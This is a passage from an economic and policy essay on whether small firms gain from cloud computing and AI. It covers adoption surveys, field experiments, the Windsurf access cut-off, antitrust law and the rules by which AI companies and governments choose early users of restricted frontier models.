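In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis used the spread of fibre broadband in the UK to estimate the effect of cloud computing on firms. Cloud services need a fast connection, and fibre reached different places at different times, so a firm's location affected when it could start using them. The researchers found that cloud computing raised revenue, employment and productivity at younger firms. Older firms did not grow, had weaker productivity gains and closed some of their sites.

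According to a 2019 summary by the think tank ITIF, an early version of the study, which used data from 2008 to 2015, found that young firms that adopted cloud services had 13% more annual employment growth than similar firms that didn't yet have the necessary broadband. This may overstate the effect of cloud computing, because it includes any gains from fibre making it easier to sell online or work with distant customers.

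Both studies found that a firm's age mattered, but they don't settle whether size does. Most young firms are small, but plenty of small firms are twenty years old and already have a server. A French study, *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024), addresses size more directly. It found that buying cloud services raised firms' long-run growth, and that smaller firms benefited more than larger ones.

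Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, studied Chinese firms after a shock that changed the cost of internet-based computing power. Industries with more cloud computing had more new firms and became less concentrated, as expected if small firms gain more. They also had more closures among firms of every size, so cheap computing made it easier to start a business but didn't reduce the risk of closing.

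Lu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for AI, which had no effect on the number of new firms and made closures less likely, mainly at larger firms. Industries that used AI became more concentrated. Firms exposed to cloud computing raised more equity and venture capital, but among firms exposed to AI, only large ones raised more equity.

This is the least encouraging result for small firms, but it may not apply to the AI they can buy today. Much of the AI in use before chat models required a firm's own data and specialists, so it was closer to Bessen's proprietary software than to a rented server. Fable and ChatGPT come ready-made, though large firms still have more data to connect to them. The Chinese results therefore don't settle whether rented AI will follow the pattern of proprietary software or that of rented servers.

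### How many small firms use AI

The best recent evidence on AI use by firm size comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and other office work. The change roughly doubled the reported rates, so earlier and later figures aren't comparable.

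Simon Willison, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), averaged six successive surveys up to 4 October for each size group.

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI at similar rates, and the very smallest are slightly ahead of the next two size groups. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, call this pattern J-shaped. A likely reason is that an owner with two employees can start using a chat application the same afternoon they decide to. Only about 10% of surveyed businesses responded during the study period, which still produced 117,000 responses.

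The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026 but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI. The October figure of 23.3% suggests that use among the smallest firms began to rise over the summer. Nationally, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the spring, businesses had predicted about 22% by the autumn, slightly less than the actual rate.

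Later figures may be harder to compare because, since 19 October, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

Figures for other countries show a wider gap. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, found that 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025. It normally defines small firms as those with 10 to 49 employees and large firms as those with 250 or more, so the smallest businesses are left out. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the small-business council ICSB, describes how the gap changed.

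| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% | 10.5 |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% | 15.9 |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% | 21.7 |

Small firms fell 11 percentage points further behind large ones, as the ICSB reports, but their rate of AI use grew proportionally faster. A large firm was 4.3 times as likely as a small one to use AI in 2023 and 3.0 times as likely in 2025. Neither the gap nor the ratio shows how long small firms will take to catch up.

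New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few firms are left to adopt them. On the simplest such curve, the odds of use, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor each year, where *p* is the share of firms using the technology. Small firms' odds rose from 0.075 to 0.212 in two years, a factor of 2.8. At that pace, small firms would need about three more years to reach large firms' 2025 odds of 1.09.

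By then, on the same assumption, about 82% of large firms would use AI, and the gap would have narrowed from 35 points to 30. When one group starts later, this curve produces a gap that widens for some years. An early slowdown in small firms' uptake of AI would be worrying, and one seems to have happened with business intelligence software, but two years of data are too few to tell whether it will happen with AI.

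AI use is also growing rapidly in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts a firm as an AI user if it has at least one of several listed technologies, such as software that generates text or recognises images. About 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees qualified in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Germany, the rate among firms of that size rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported in November.

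Other surveys give much higher figures. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger European firms used AI or algorithmic management, a broader category than AI alone. An OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries found 61%, but it reached them through online platforms, so, as Inc. Arabia notes, the sample leans towards firms already comfortable with technology. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69% in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Census and OECD statistics are better guides to small firms because their samples are designed to represent all businesses in each size group.

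Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. In the Census data, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a euro-area study in which only 7% of firms called their use significant. Larger and younger firms were ahead, especially those founded around or after late 2022. Yotzov and colleagues also found more use at younger firms, similar to the cloud results.

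The Census question can miss some use at small firms too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Staff at some firms were using AI that the firm had never formally adopted.

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. If a firm got that whole gain nine weeks before a competitor, its advantage would be

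1.4% × 9/52 ≈ 0.24%

of a year's output, or about a quarter of the 0.9% calculated earlier. The executives' forecasts are guesses, however, and they made them before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

### Experiments with small firms

Adoption surveys can't show whether AI makes a firm more successful, because successful firms may be more likely to try it. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool.

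*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with very small businesses. Some of the 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya received a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

The average combined opposite results for stronger and weaker businesses. Entrepreneurs who had been doing better than most before the experiment improved by about 15%, while the rest did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose and how they carried them out.

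Understaffed organisations have a similar problem with security findings. The experiment is limited evidence about 2026 because it used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a newer model might give weaker entrepreneurs better advice. Splitting the sample into stronger and weaker businesses also leaves fewer people in each group, so the two percentages are much less certain than the finding of no large average effect.

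In a second setting, an international online shopping platform, smaller and newer sellers gained more from AI than larger and older ones. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments there with millions of customers and products. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the platform added AI to seven parts of its service, such as answering customers' questions and writing product descriptions. The increase in sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on how good the existing service had been.

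The sellers in this experiment didn't have to choose a model, write instructions or judge advice, because the platform did this for them. A small shop with no staff to answer questions at night gains a lot from a chatbot, while a large seller may already have a call centre. The result may not apply to tasks for which nobody has built a ready-made tool. The experiment also measured sales on only one platform, and some of the extra sales may have been taken from sellers elsewhere.

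Start-ups are the most likely to work out their own uses for AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 start-ups and showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The typical firm may have gained much less, because a few successes account for most of the revenue in any group of start-ups. These founders were also much better prepared to experiment than the average small business owner.

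The experiments differ too much to combine into one estimate. They are consistent with the idea that small firms gain when someone else does the adaptation or when the owner can do it. None compared firms that got a stronger model early with firms that got it later.

The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises* lists four conditions for small firms to adopt AI: connectivity; finance; skills; and data, algorithms and computing power. Selective access affects only part of the last condition. A local builder who has never used a chat application, for example, loses nothing when Anthropic rejects an applicant for Mythos.

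### Where the cloud comparison fails

Cloud computing spread without providers vetting their customers. From 2006, anyone with a payment card could rent storage from Amazon, and servers followed in 2007 after a trial with limited places. A two-founder start-up could buy the same service as a bank, though banks could later negotiate lower prices. The good results for young firms come from this kind of open market.

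Fable 5.2 and the general GPT-6 models are sold in much the same way as cloud computing, so the cloud studies are a reasonable guide to them. A young firm without old systems to replace can start at once, pay only for what it uses and stop if the business fails. Only approved customers can rent Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, however, and none of the cloud studies measured what happens to firms that a supplier has refused.

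Large companies had their own data centres and reasons to keep using them, so new firms could adopt cloud computing while established competitors hesitated. Project Glasswing, by contrast, began with Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so any advantage a young security firm might have had from moving first went to companies that were already large.

For the firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have not approved, Bessen's proprietary software may be the closer precedent. A competitor has a tool they can't buy and can use it to improve its work for as long as the restriction lasts. But Bessen's large firms had paid for their own software, and a rival with enough money could in principle develop something similar. A firm without approved access can't develop its own frontier model, though it can use an open-weight model, which by November was four to five months behind.

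Renting AI, like renting cloud computing, leaves a customer dependent on the supplier. Firms that had built their work around Fable 5 discovered this during the June shutdown. Large firms could more easily keep a second supplier ready, but a small firm can reduce the risk by writing its software to work with several models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models good enough for most office work.

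Firms without approval also have less time to learn. New cloud customers took up to four years to become as efficient as experienced ones, but they could start learning the day they signed up. A security-testing firm without approval can practise with a public model only on tasks the safeguards allow, while its approved competitors can also learn from the tasks that are blocked.

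## How selective access affects competition

When Anthropic denies a security-testing firm early access to a model, the firm loses something it needs for its work. Its customers may hardly notice, because other testing firms still compete for their business. Competition authorities mainly protect customers, so harm to one firm rarely interests them.

Analyses of competition usually start with market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or offer worse terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. A firm with market power over an input can also use that power against customers that compete with it in another market. Economists call this foreclosure. For example, a flour mill that owns a bakery could stop selling flour to a rival bakery, or deliver it late.

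Regulators ask whether a supplier can harm a rival by cutting off its supply, whether the supplier gains from doing so, and whether competition suffers. Suppose a mill that owns a bakery stops selling flour to a competing bakery. The mill can't do much harm if another mill sells equally good flour. It gains little if the competing bakery's customers go to the supermarket instead. If the town has five more bakeries, bread will probably cost the same whatever happens to this one.

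Foreclosure also has to be the supplier's choice. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a US government order, as Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, and lost its sales of both models.

### When cutting off a rival pays

AI companies often compete with their own customers. Anthropic sells Claude to firms that make coding tools and also sells its own, Claude Code. OpenAI does the same with its models and Codex.

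Suppose an AI company earns a profit of *m* a month on each user of an independent coding tool that runs on its model, and *M* on each subscriber to its own tool. If it cuts the independent tool off, a share *s* of the users moves to the company's own tool. A share *r* moves to other tools that use the same model, and the rest end up with a different company's model. The cut-off pays if

*sM* + *rm* > *m*

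The table shows the change in the AI company's monthly profit per 100 users, assuming that *m* is $6 and *M* is $12. In the last column, the company has no spare chips and can sell any capacity it frees up to someone else at the same profit.

| Users who move to the AI company's tool | Users who move to other tools with the same model | Change with spare capacity | Change with no spare capacity |
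|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | −$360 | +$60 |
| 30% | 40% | $0 | +$180 |
| 50% | 40% | +$240 | +$300 |

A company with spare capacity that cuts off a competitor needs to win over a large share of the competitor's users to gain from doing so. When chips are scarce, it gains from any user who switches to it, because it can resell the capacity freed by the rest. A shortage is a genuine reason to drop a customer, but it also makes dropping a competitor cheaper.

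The dollar figures are made up, and the formula leaves out a cost that could be larger than any of them. Other tool makers will see what happened and may add a second supplier to avoid the same outcome.

### Coding tools and the Windsurf case

The best-documented case began in June 2025, when Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of three Claude 3.x models. Windsurf, a start-up with a popular AI coding tool, wrote in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had received less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. Other providers could replace some of the lost capacity, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice.

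Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd" and also cited limited computing capacity. But nobody had confirmed the takeover, and Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out.

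Anthropic could clearly hurt Windsurf, which stopped offering the three models directly to free users and warned paying customers about possible shortages. But Windsurf could still offer Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it discounted by a quarter, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. How much these alternatives protected Windsurf depends on how much a coding tool's quality comes from the model. Windsurf said its value lay in the product around the model, though it had a commercial interest in saying so. The Decoder noted the opposite view, that a coding tool is only as good as the code it produces, but also considered the top models to have become very close in quality.

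Anthropic also stood to gain, since Windsurf competed with Claude Code. The harm to competition is less clear. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf lacked direct access to Claude 4 on the model's launch day, while rival tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot had it. A programmer who wanted Claude could therefore use another tool.

The restriction was also short, lasting about six weeks. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, and Cognition, which makes Devin, agreed to buy the company instead. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. No public figures show how many customers Windsurf lost during the restriction. With a reported price of $3 billion in the OpenAI deal, Windsurf was also not a typical small firm. A start-up with ten employees and one supplier might not have survived the same restriction.

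Anthropic made a similar decision on 1 August 2025, when it ended OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's engineers having used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI called its use standard industry practice. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic offered to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, and OpenAI replied that its own API was still available to Anthropic.

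OpenAI had its own frontier models, so it could manage without Claude. The contract term that Anthropic relied on matters more to small firms. It bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, and more products compete with Anthropic whenever it enters a new market. A start-up that sold code scans built on Claude became a competitor when Anthropic launched Claude Security, even though the start-up had changed nothing. Anthropic would not necessarily cut it off, but the start-up's investors have to consider the possibility.

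Being ready on launch day is a less visible advantage of early access. Tool makers have to test each new model with their products because instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one. The AI company's own product team can do this before release, but outsiders can only do it if the company lets them in early. During the GPT-5.6 preview, about 20 companies had 13 days to adapt their products. Competitors that needed the same amount of time but had to start at release would have finished up to 13 days later. Few business customers change their software over a delay like that, but individual programmers are more likely to because they can switch tools in an afternoon.

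### Security products

Security firms compete for admission to the restricted programmes because approval helps them sell. Simulint's blog post *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* argues that established firms will gain most. Palo Alto Networks grew in the late 2000s by challenging how existing firewalls worked. According to the post, such a newcomer would probably do less well if a closed group of large vendors got the strongest tools first, because those vendors would learn new techniques sooner and build them into their products. The post offers no evidence that this has happened since April, and Simulint, as a security vendor, has an interest in the answer.

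A simple model shows how much a firm gains from admission and who loses. Suppose ten firms share a market and start out equally attractive to customers. Each firm's market share is its attractiveness divided by the total for all ten, and admission makes a firm 50% more attractive.

| Approved firms | Market share of each approved firm | Market share of each excluded firm | Excluded firm's loss of sales |
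|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0% | – |
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 8.7% | 13% |
| 6 | 11.5% | 7.7% | 23% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 6.9% | 31% |

Approval is most valuable to a firm when few others have it, while an excluded firm is hurt most once nearly all its competitors have been let in. Customers are better off in the last row because nine firms now do better work, so competition can be healthier even when the last excluded firm is worst off. Anthropic's and OpenAI's expansions this autumn probably moved the market down this table, which helps small testing firms that can now qualify and hurts those that still cannot.

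The 50% figure is a guess, and the model assumes that customers do not spend more on security when security improves. If they did, the excluded firms would lose less.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run their own access programme, so a security firm refused by one can apply to the others. It can also run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable open-weight model, if it can afford the hardware. These alternatives limit each AI company's power over security firms much more than they did in April.

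The AI companies also have reasons to approve firms that compete with them. Each approved security firm pays for the model and brings its own customers. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their models' most dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers, at a time when both companies were considering going public. But Anthropic also wants Claude Security to succeed, which gives it a reason to refuse competitors. The reasons to approve them seem to have been stronger so far, since security vendors already run Mythos 5 inside their own products. There are no public figures on how many small security firms either company has turned away.

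### AI companies and their cloud partners

The large cloud companies had preferential rights to new AI models well before 2026. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The study draws on internal documents up to September 2024 and omits many details to protect trade secrets.

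At least one contract between an AI company and its cloud partner effectively barred the AI company from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better model for its direct customers. This clause protects small firms that buy AI through that cloud, because they get new models as soon as anyone else. But it also stops the AI company from using earlier releases to win customers from its partner, and it doesn't help customers of other clouds. Several partnerships also limited what the AI company could share with rival cloud providers.

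In several partnerships, the cloud companies had access not only to models but also to the AI company's intellectual property, such as its training methods, and sometimes had the right to commercialise it. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one could see revenue and customer numbers for its partner's API. Since the cloud companies also sell their own AI, they could use what they learned to decide what to build next.

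FTC staff said that a cloud company might limit the computing power available to AI companies other than its partner. They also found a shortage that was not meant to harm a competitor. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts but could not sign long contracts.

FTC staff did not say in the study that anyone broke the law. They wrote that the effect on competition would depend on the available substitutes, how important the product was to competitors, and conditions in both markets, none of which they had investigated. The report came out at the very end of the Biden administration, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) noted, so a new FTC majority had to decide what to do with it.

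Restrictions on access can also protect the leading AI companies from newcomers. According to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Anthropic deliberately held back Fable 5.2's progress on work that speeds up frontier AI development, such as improving model architectures. ChatGPT wrote the article's text, so it is weaker evidence than a news report. If the article is right, a start-up that wants to train a rival model gets less out of Fable 5.2 than a law firm does. Anthropic gives safety as the reason, and the restriction may well make sense on those grounds, but it also helps Anthropic commercially.

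Buyers can respond to restrictions by switching to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July when it turned to GLM 5.2. Each switch gives an open-weight developer another user and a reason to improve its product. Restrictions therefore protect leading developers only while open-weight models are clearly worse.

An agreement among the leading companies would be more worrying because it would also leave customers with no competitor to switch to. In September, chatbot subscribers sued over a deal between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to slow AI development (So, 2026, *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*). AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'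 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A slowdown may reduce the risks of AI, but it would also give firms that already have early access more time to benefit from that access.

### Rivals among the first users

Anthropic's choice of launch partners suggests that it did not intend to use Project Glasswing against its competitors. The partners included Google, whose Gemini is the most direct competitor to Claude after OpenAI's models, and Microsoft, whose Copilot competes with Claude for office customers. The launch partners also compete with each other, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest clouds.

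Amazon's and Google's access is weaker evidence than it looks because both companies own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude through their clouds, so they make money if Mythos does. Anthropic also depends on them for computing power, so refusing them access would have hurt its own business.

That dependence suggests why large rivals get access. Unlike a small tool maker, they can offer something in return or retaliate. The membership list is therefore good evidence that Anthropic did not use Glasswing to shut out its biggest competitors, but much weaker evidence that it did not shut out small ones. In the Windsurf case, a threat of competition from OpenAI was enough for Anthropic to cut off a smaller firm.

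The length of the restrictions is better evidence of how they affect small firms. GPT-5.6 was available only to selected companies for 13 days, and Fable 5 ended Glasswing's advantage in ordinary work after nine weeks. It is hard to drive a competitor out of business that quickly. The restrictions that have lasted since April cover security work, the one market where lasting harm to small firms is plausible.

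### What competition law can reach

In the US, a firm can generally choose its customers and refuse to sell to rivals. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) describes the exception for a monopolist that controls an input its rivals need. The monopolist can break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, if it impairs rivals' ability to compete by refusing to sell them the input or by selling it only on discriminatory terms. A court can then order it to deal with them.

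Refusal-to-deal cases are hard to win, so companies accused of locking in customers often argue that the complaint is really about a refusal to deal. Apple, Google and Live Nation all failed with this argument, according to *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025). An AI company that declines to sell is therefore probably legally safer than one that sells only to customers who agree to avoid its competitors.

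EU law applies only to firms with a dominant position, but it requires more of them. The guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 3 September (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026) treat dominance as generally unlikely below a 40% market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). The table compares the two systems.

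| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply a rival | Usually lawful, even for a large firm | Unlawful for a dominant firm if the input is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition in the rival's market, and nothing justifies it |
| Refusing access to a platform built for outsiders | No separate rule | Can be unlawful even if access is not indispensable |
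| Supplying a rival on worse terms | Can be unlawful if a monopolist controls an input that rivals need | Can be unlawful without meeting the strict test for refusals |

Paul, Weiss' *ECJ Hands Down Landmark Decision on Access Restriction Abuses* traces the strict EU test to a 1998 case about a newspaper's home-delivery network. The looser test comes from a dispute in which Google kept an electric-vehicle charging app off Android Auto, its software for cars. The EU's highest court reasoned that Google had built Android Auto for other firms to use, so opening it to one more would not discourage investment. In the Google Shopping case, the court also decided that a dominant firm may have to give others access on equal terms with its own services. Slaughter and May's *The expanding reach of Article 102* (2026) calls the result somewhat perverse, because a firm that keeps its platform closed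 has fewer duties than one that opens it.

Claude looks like a platform built for others, since thousands of firms build products on it. If Anthropic were dominant, it would probably struggle under the looser test to justify cutting off a firm over a possible change of owner, as it did with Windsurf, because that is neither a technical nor a security problem. Refusing Mythos 5.2 to a firm that fails a background check would be much easier to defend, since EU law accepts security as a justification. The difficult case would be refusing a firm that meets every published requirement but sells a competitor to Claude Security.

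However, it is doubtful that any AI company is dominant. Customers can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several open-weight developers for ordinary work. A regulator might find that one company has a share above 40% if it looked only at models approved for advanced security work, but the existence of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a strong argument against defining the market so narrowly.

Competition cases are also slow. The Italian authority fined Google over Android Auto in 2021, and the EU court did not rule until 2025, whereas the open-weight models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview. An authority can act faster by imposing interim measures, which apply until it reaches a final decision. According to Hetzscholdt's article, the European Commission used them to order Meta to restore WhatsApp access for other companies' AI assistants on the earlier terms.

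Other recent cases involve AI but not early access to models. In 2026, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026), but it concerns risks to people (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). In 2025, the European Commission began examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to publishers' content (JD Supra, *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*). As in the Glasswing dispute, rivals complain that one company gets an input on better terms, but here the input is text and Google is supplying itself.

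## Who should choose the first users, and by what rules

Competition law rarely helps a firm that an AI company turns away, and a ruling would probably come long after the chosen firms' head start had ended. The rules for choosing the first users therefore matter more than any later remedy. AI companies and the US government used three methods to choose them in 2026, and some researchers want a fourth, a programme run by a public body.

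| Who chooses | Who can hold them to account | Who tends to miss out | What an excluded organisation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, by its own judgement (Glasswing in April) | Its owners and customers | Organisations the company doesn't know, and most countries | Lobby the company |
| The government, customer by customer (GPT-5.6 in June) | Congress and voters, if they can find out what happened | Firms whose names the company never puts forward | Nothing formal |
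| The company, under published criteria (Anthropic's tiers, Daybreak) | Its owners and customers, plus anyone who compares its decisions with the criteria | Firms without the right documents, and those that never apply | Apply again |
| A public body, under a law (proposed) | Congress and the courts | Organisations abroad or outside the priority sectors | Sue, if the law allows it |

### Company judgement and government approval

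Anthropic picked Glasswing's launch partners itself, which was quick. It knew more than anybody else about what the model could do, but less about who was most at risk. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that AI companies lack the government's classified intelligence. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure also seemed less involved in the early programmes than technology firms. An organisation that Anthropic left out could lobby it to reconsider.

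In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI gave the government customers' names and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). A firm therefore could not enter the process unless OpenAI proposed it.

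OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, Axios reported, but had not expected to need approval for each customer. It accepted the limits because it thought this was the surest way to reach general release within weeks, but it objected to making the arrangement permanent because that would deny the strongest models to people who need them, including security teams and partners abroad. Its objection is partly commercial, since it loses sales whenever it has to hold a model back. But it is right that the restriction kept GPT-5.6 from far more defenders than the 20 or so companies that received it.

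Government approval also made it unclear who was responsible. OpenAI said that the first customers needed government clearance, while a White House official told Axios that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". A firm hoping to be the next partner could have heard from each side that the other had the final say. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without published criteria or an appeal, officials could favour some companies and leave the others with no legal recourse.

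### What the 2026 executive order requires

The government's role now rests on Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 June. It gives instructions to federal agencies, not to AI companies, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which an AI company can:

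- ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. No customer has the model during that period, so none gains an advantage. The trusted partners' head start begins when they get the model, and the order does not limit how long that head start can last. For example, if the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, an ordinary customer would wait 43 days but be only 13 days behind the partners.

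The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the broad aims of secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a rejected firm could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

Another part of the order could help small organisations more. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to start making security tools easier to get for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and help decide which patches are most urgent. An office that can't install every update would probably gain more from a reliable list of priorities than from access to a model.

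The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Outsiders also did not know who the trusted partners would be, according to the same article. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October. Officials may have good reason to hide the details of their hacking tests, which could help an adversary, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing a trusted hospital or bank.

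Small AI companies also have a stake in these rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials presented the framework to only a handful of companies. Some open-model developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Neither side can test its view while the framework's text is secret.

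In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the June export controls on Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. For example, he notes that the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. An analyst at the R Street Institute, which usually favours less regulation than Conner does, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

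Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant that power only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. These safeguards would help in a long dispute, such as the one over export controls, but would do little for a firm left out of a 13-day preview, which would end before a judge could hear the case. An appeal over early access has to be decided within days, so it probably needs an independent reviewer with a deadline.

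### Published criteria

Published criteria at least let a rejected firm see what it lacks. In September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, about ten times Glasswing's membership in June. OpenAI's help page lists the factors it considers: the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An applicant can document its identity and plans, but the last factor is more subjective and probably favours firms that are already well known.

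The company still judges its own decisions. After an error at OpenAI disrupted some users' access to Daybreak Blue, the company posted troubleshooting instructions telling those who had received an email about it to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. These users had done nothing wrong, so a rejected first-time applicant is unlikely to get a better appeal.

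OpenAI has a simpler rule for public bodies. Under its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified US government entity is approved for Daybreak Blue. A small town only has to prove that it is a town, not that it matters more than other applicants. The drawback is that being a government entity doesn't show how well an organisation protects its login details. This matters less for Blue, whose models still refuse the most dangerous requests, than it would for Red, which requires a separate application.

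AI companies could extend the same approach to other groups that are easy to verify, such as licensed hospitals and water systems. Small security-testing firms would still need individual checks because anyone can register a company and call it a security firm.

### A publicly run programme

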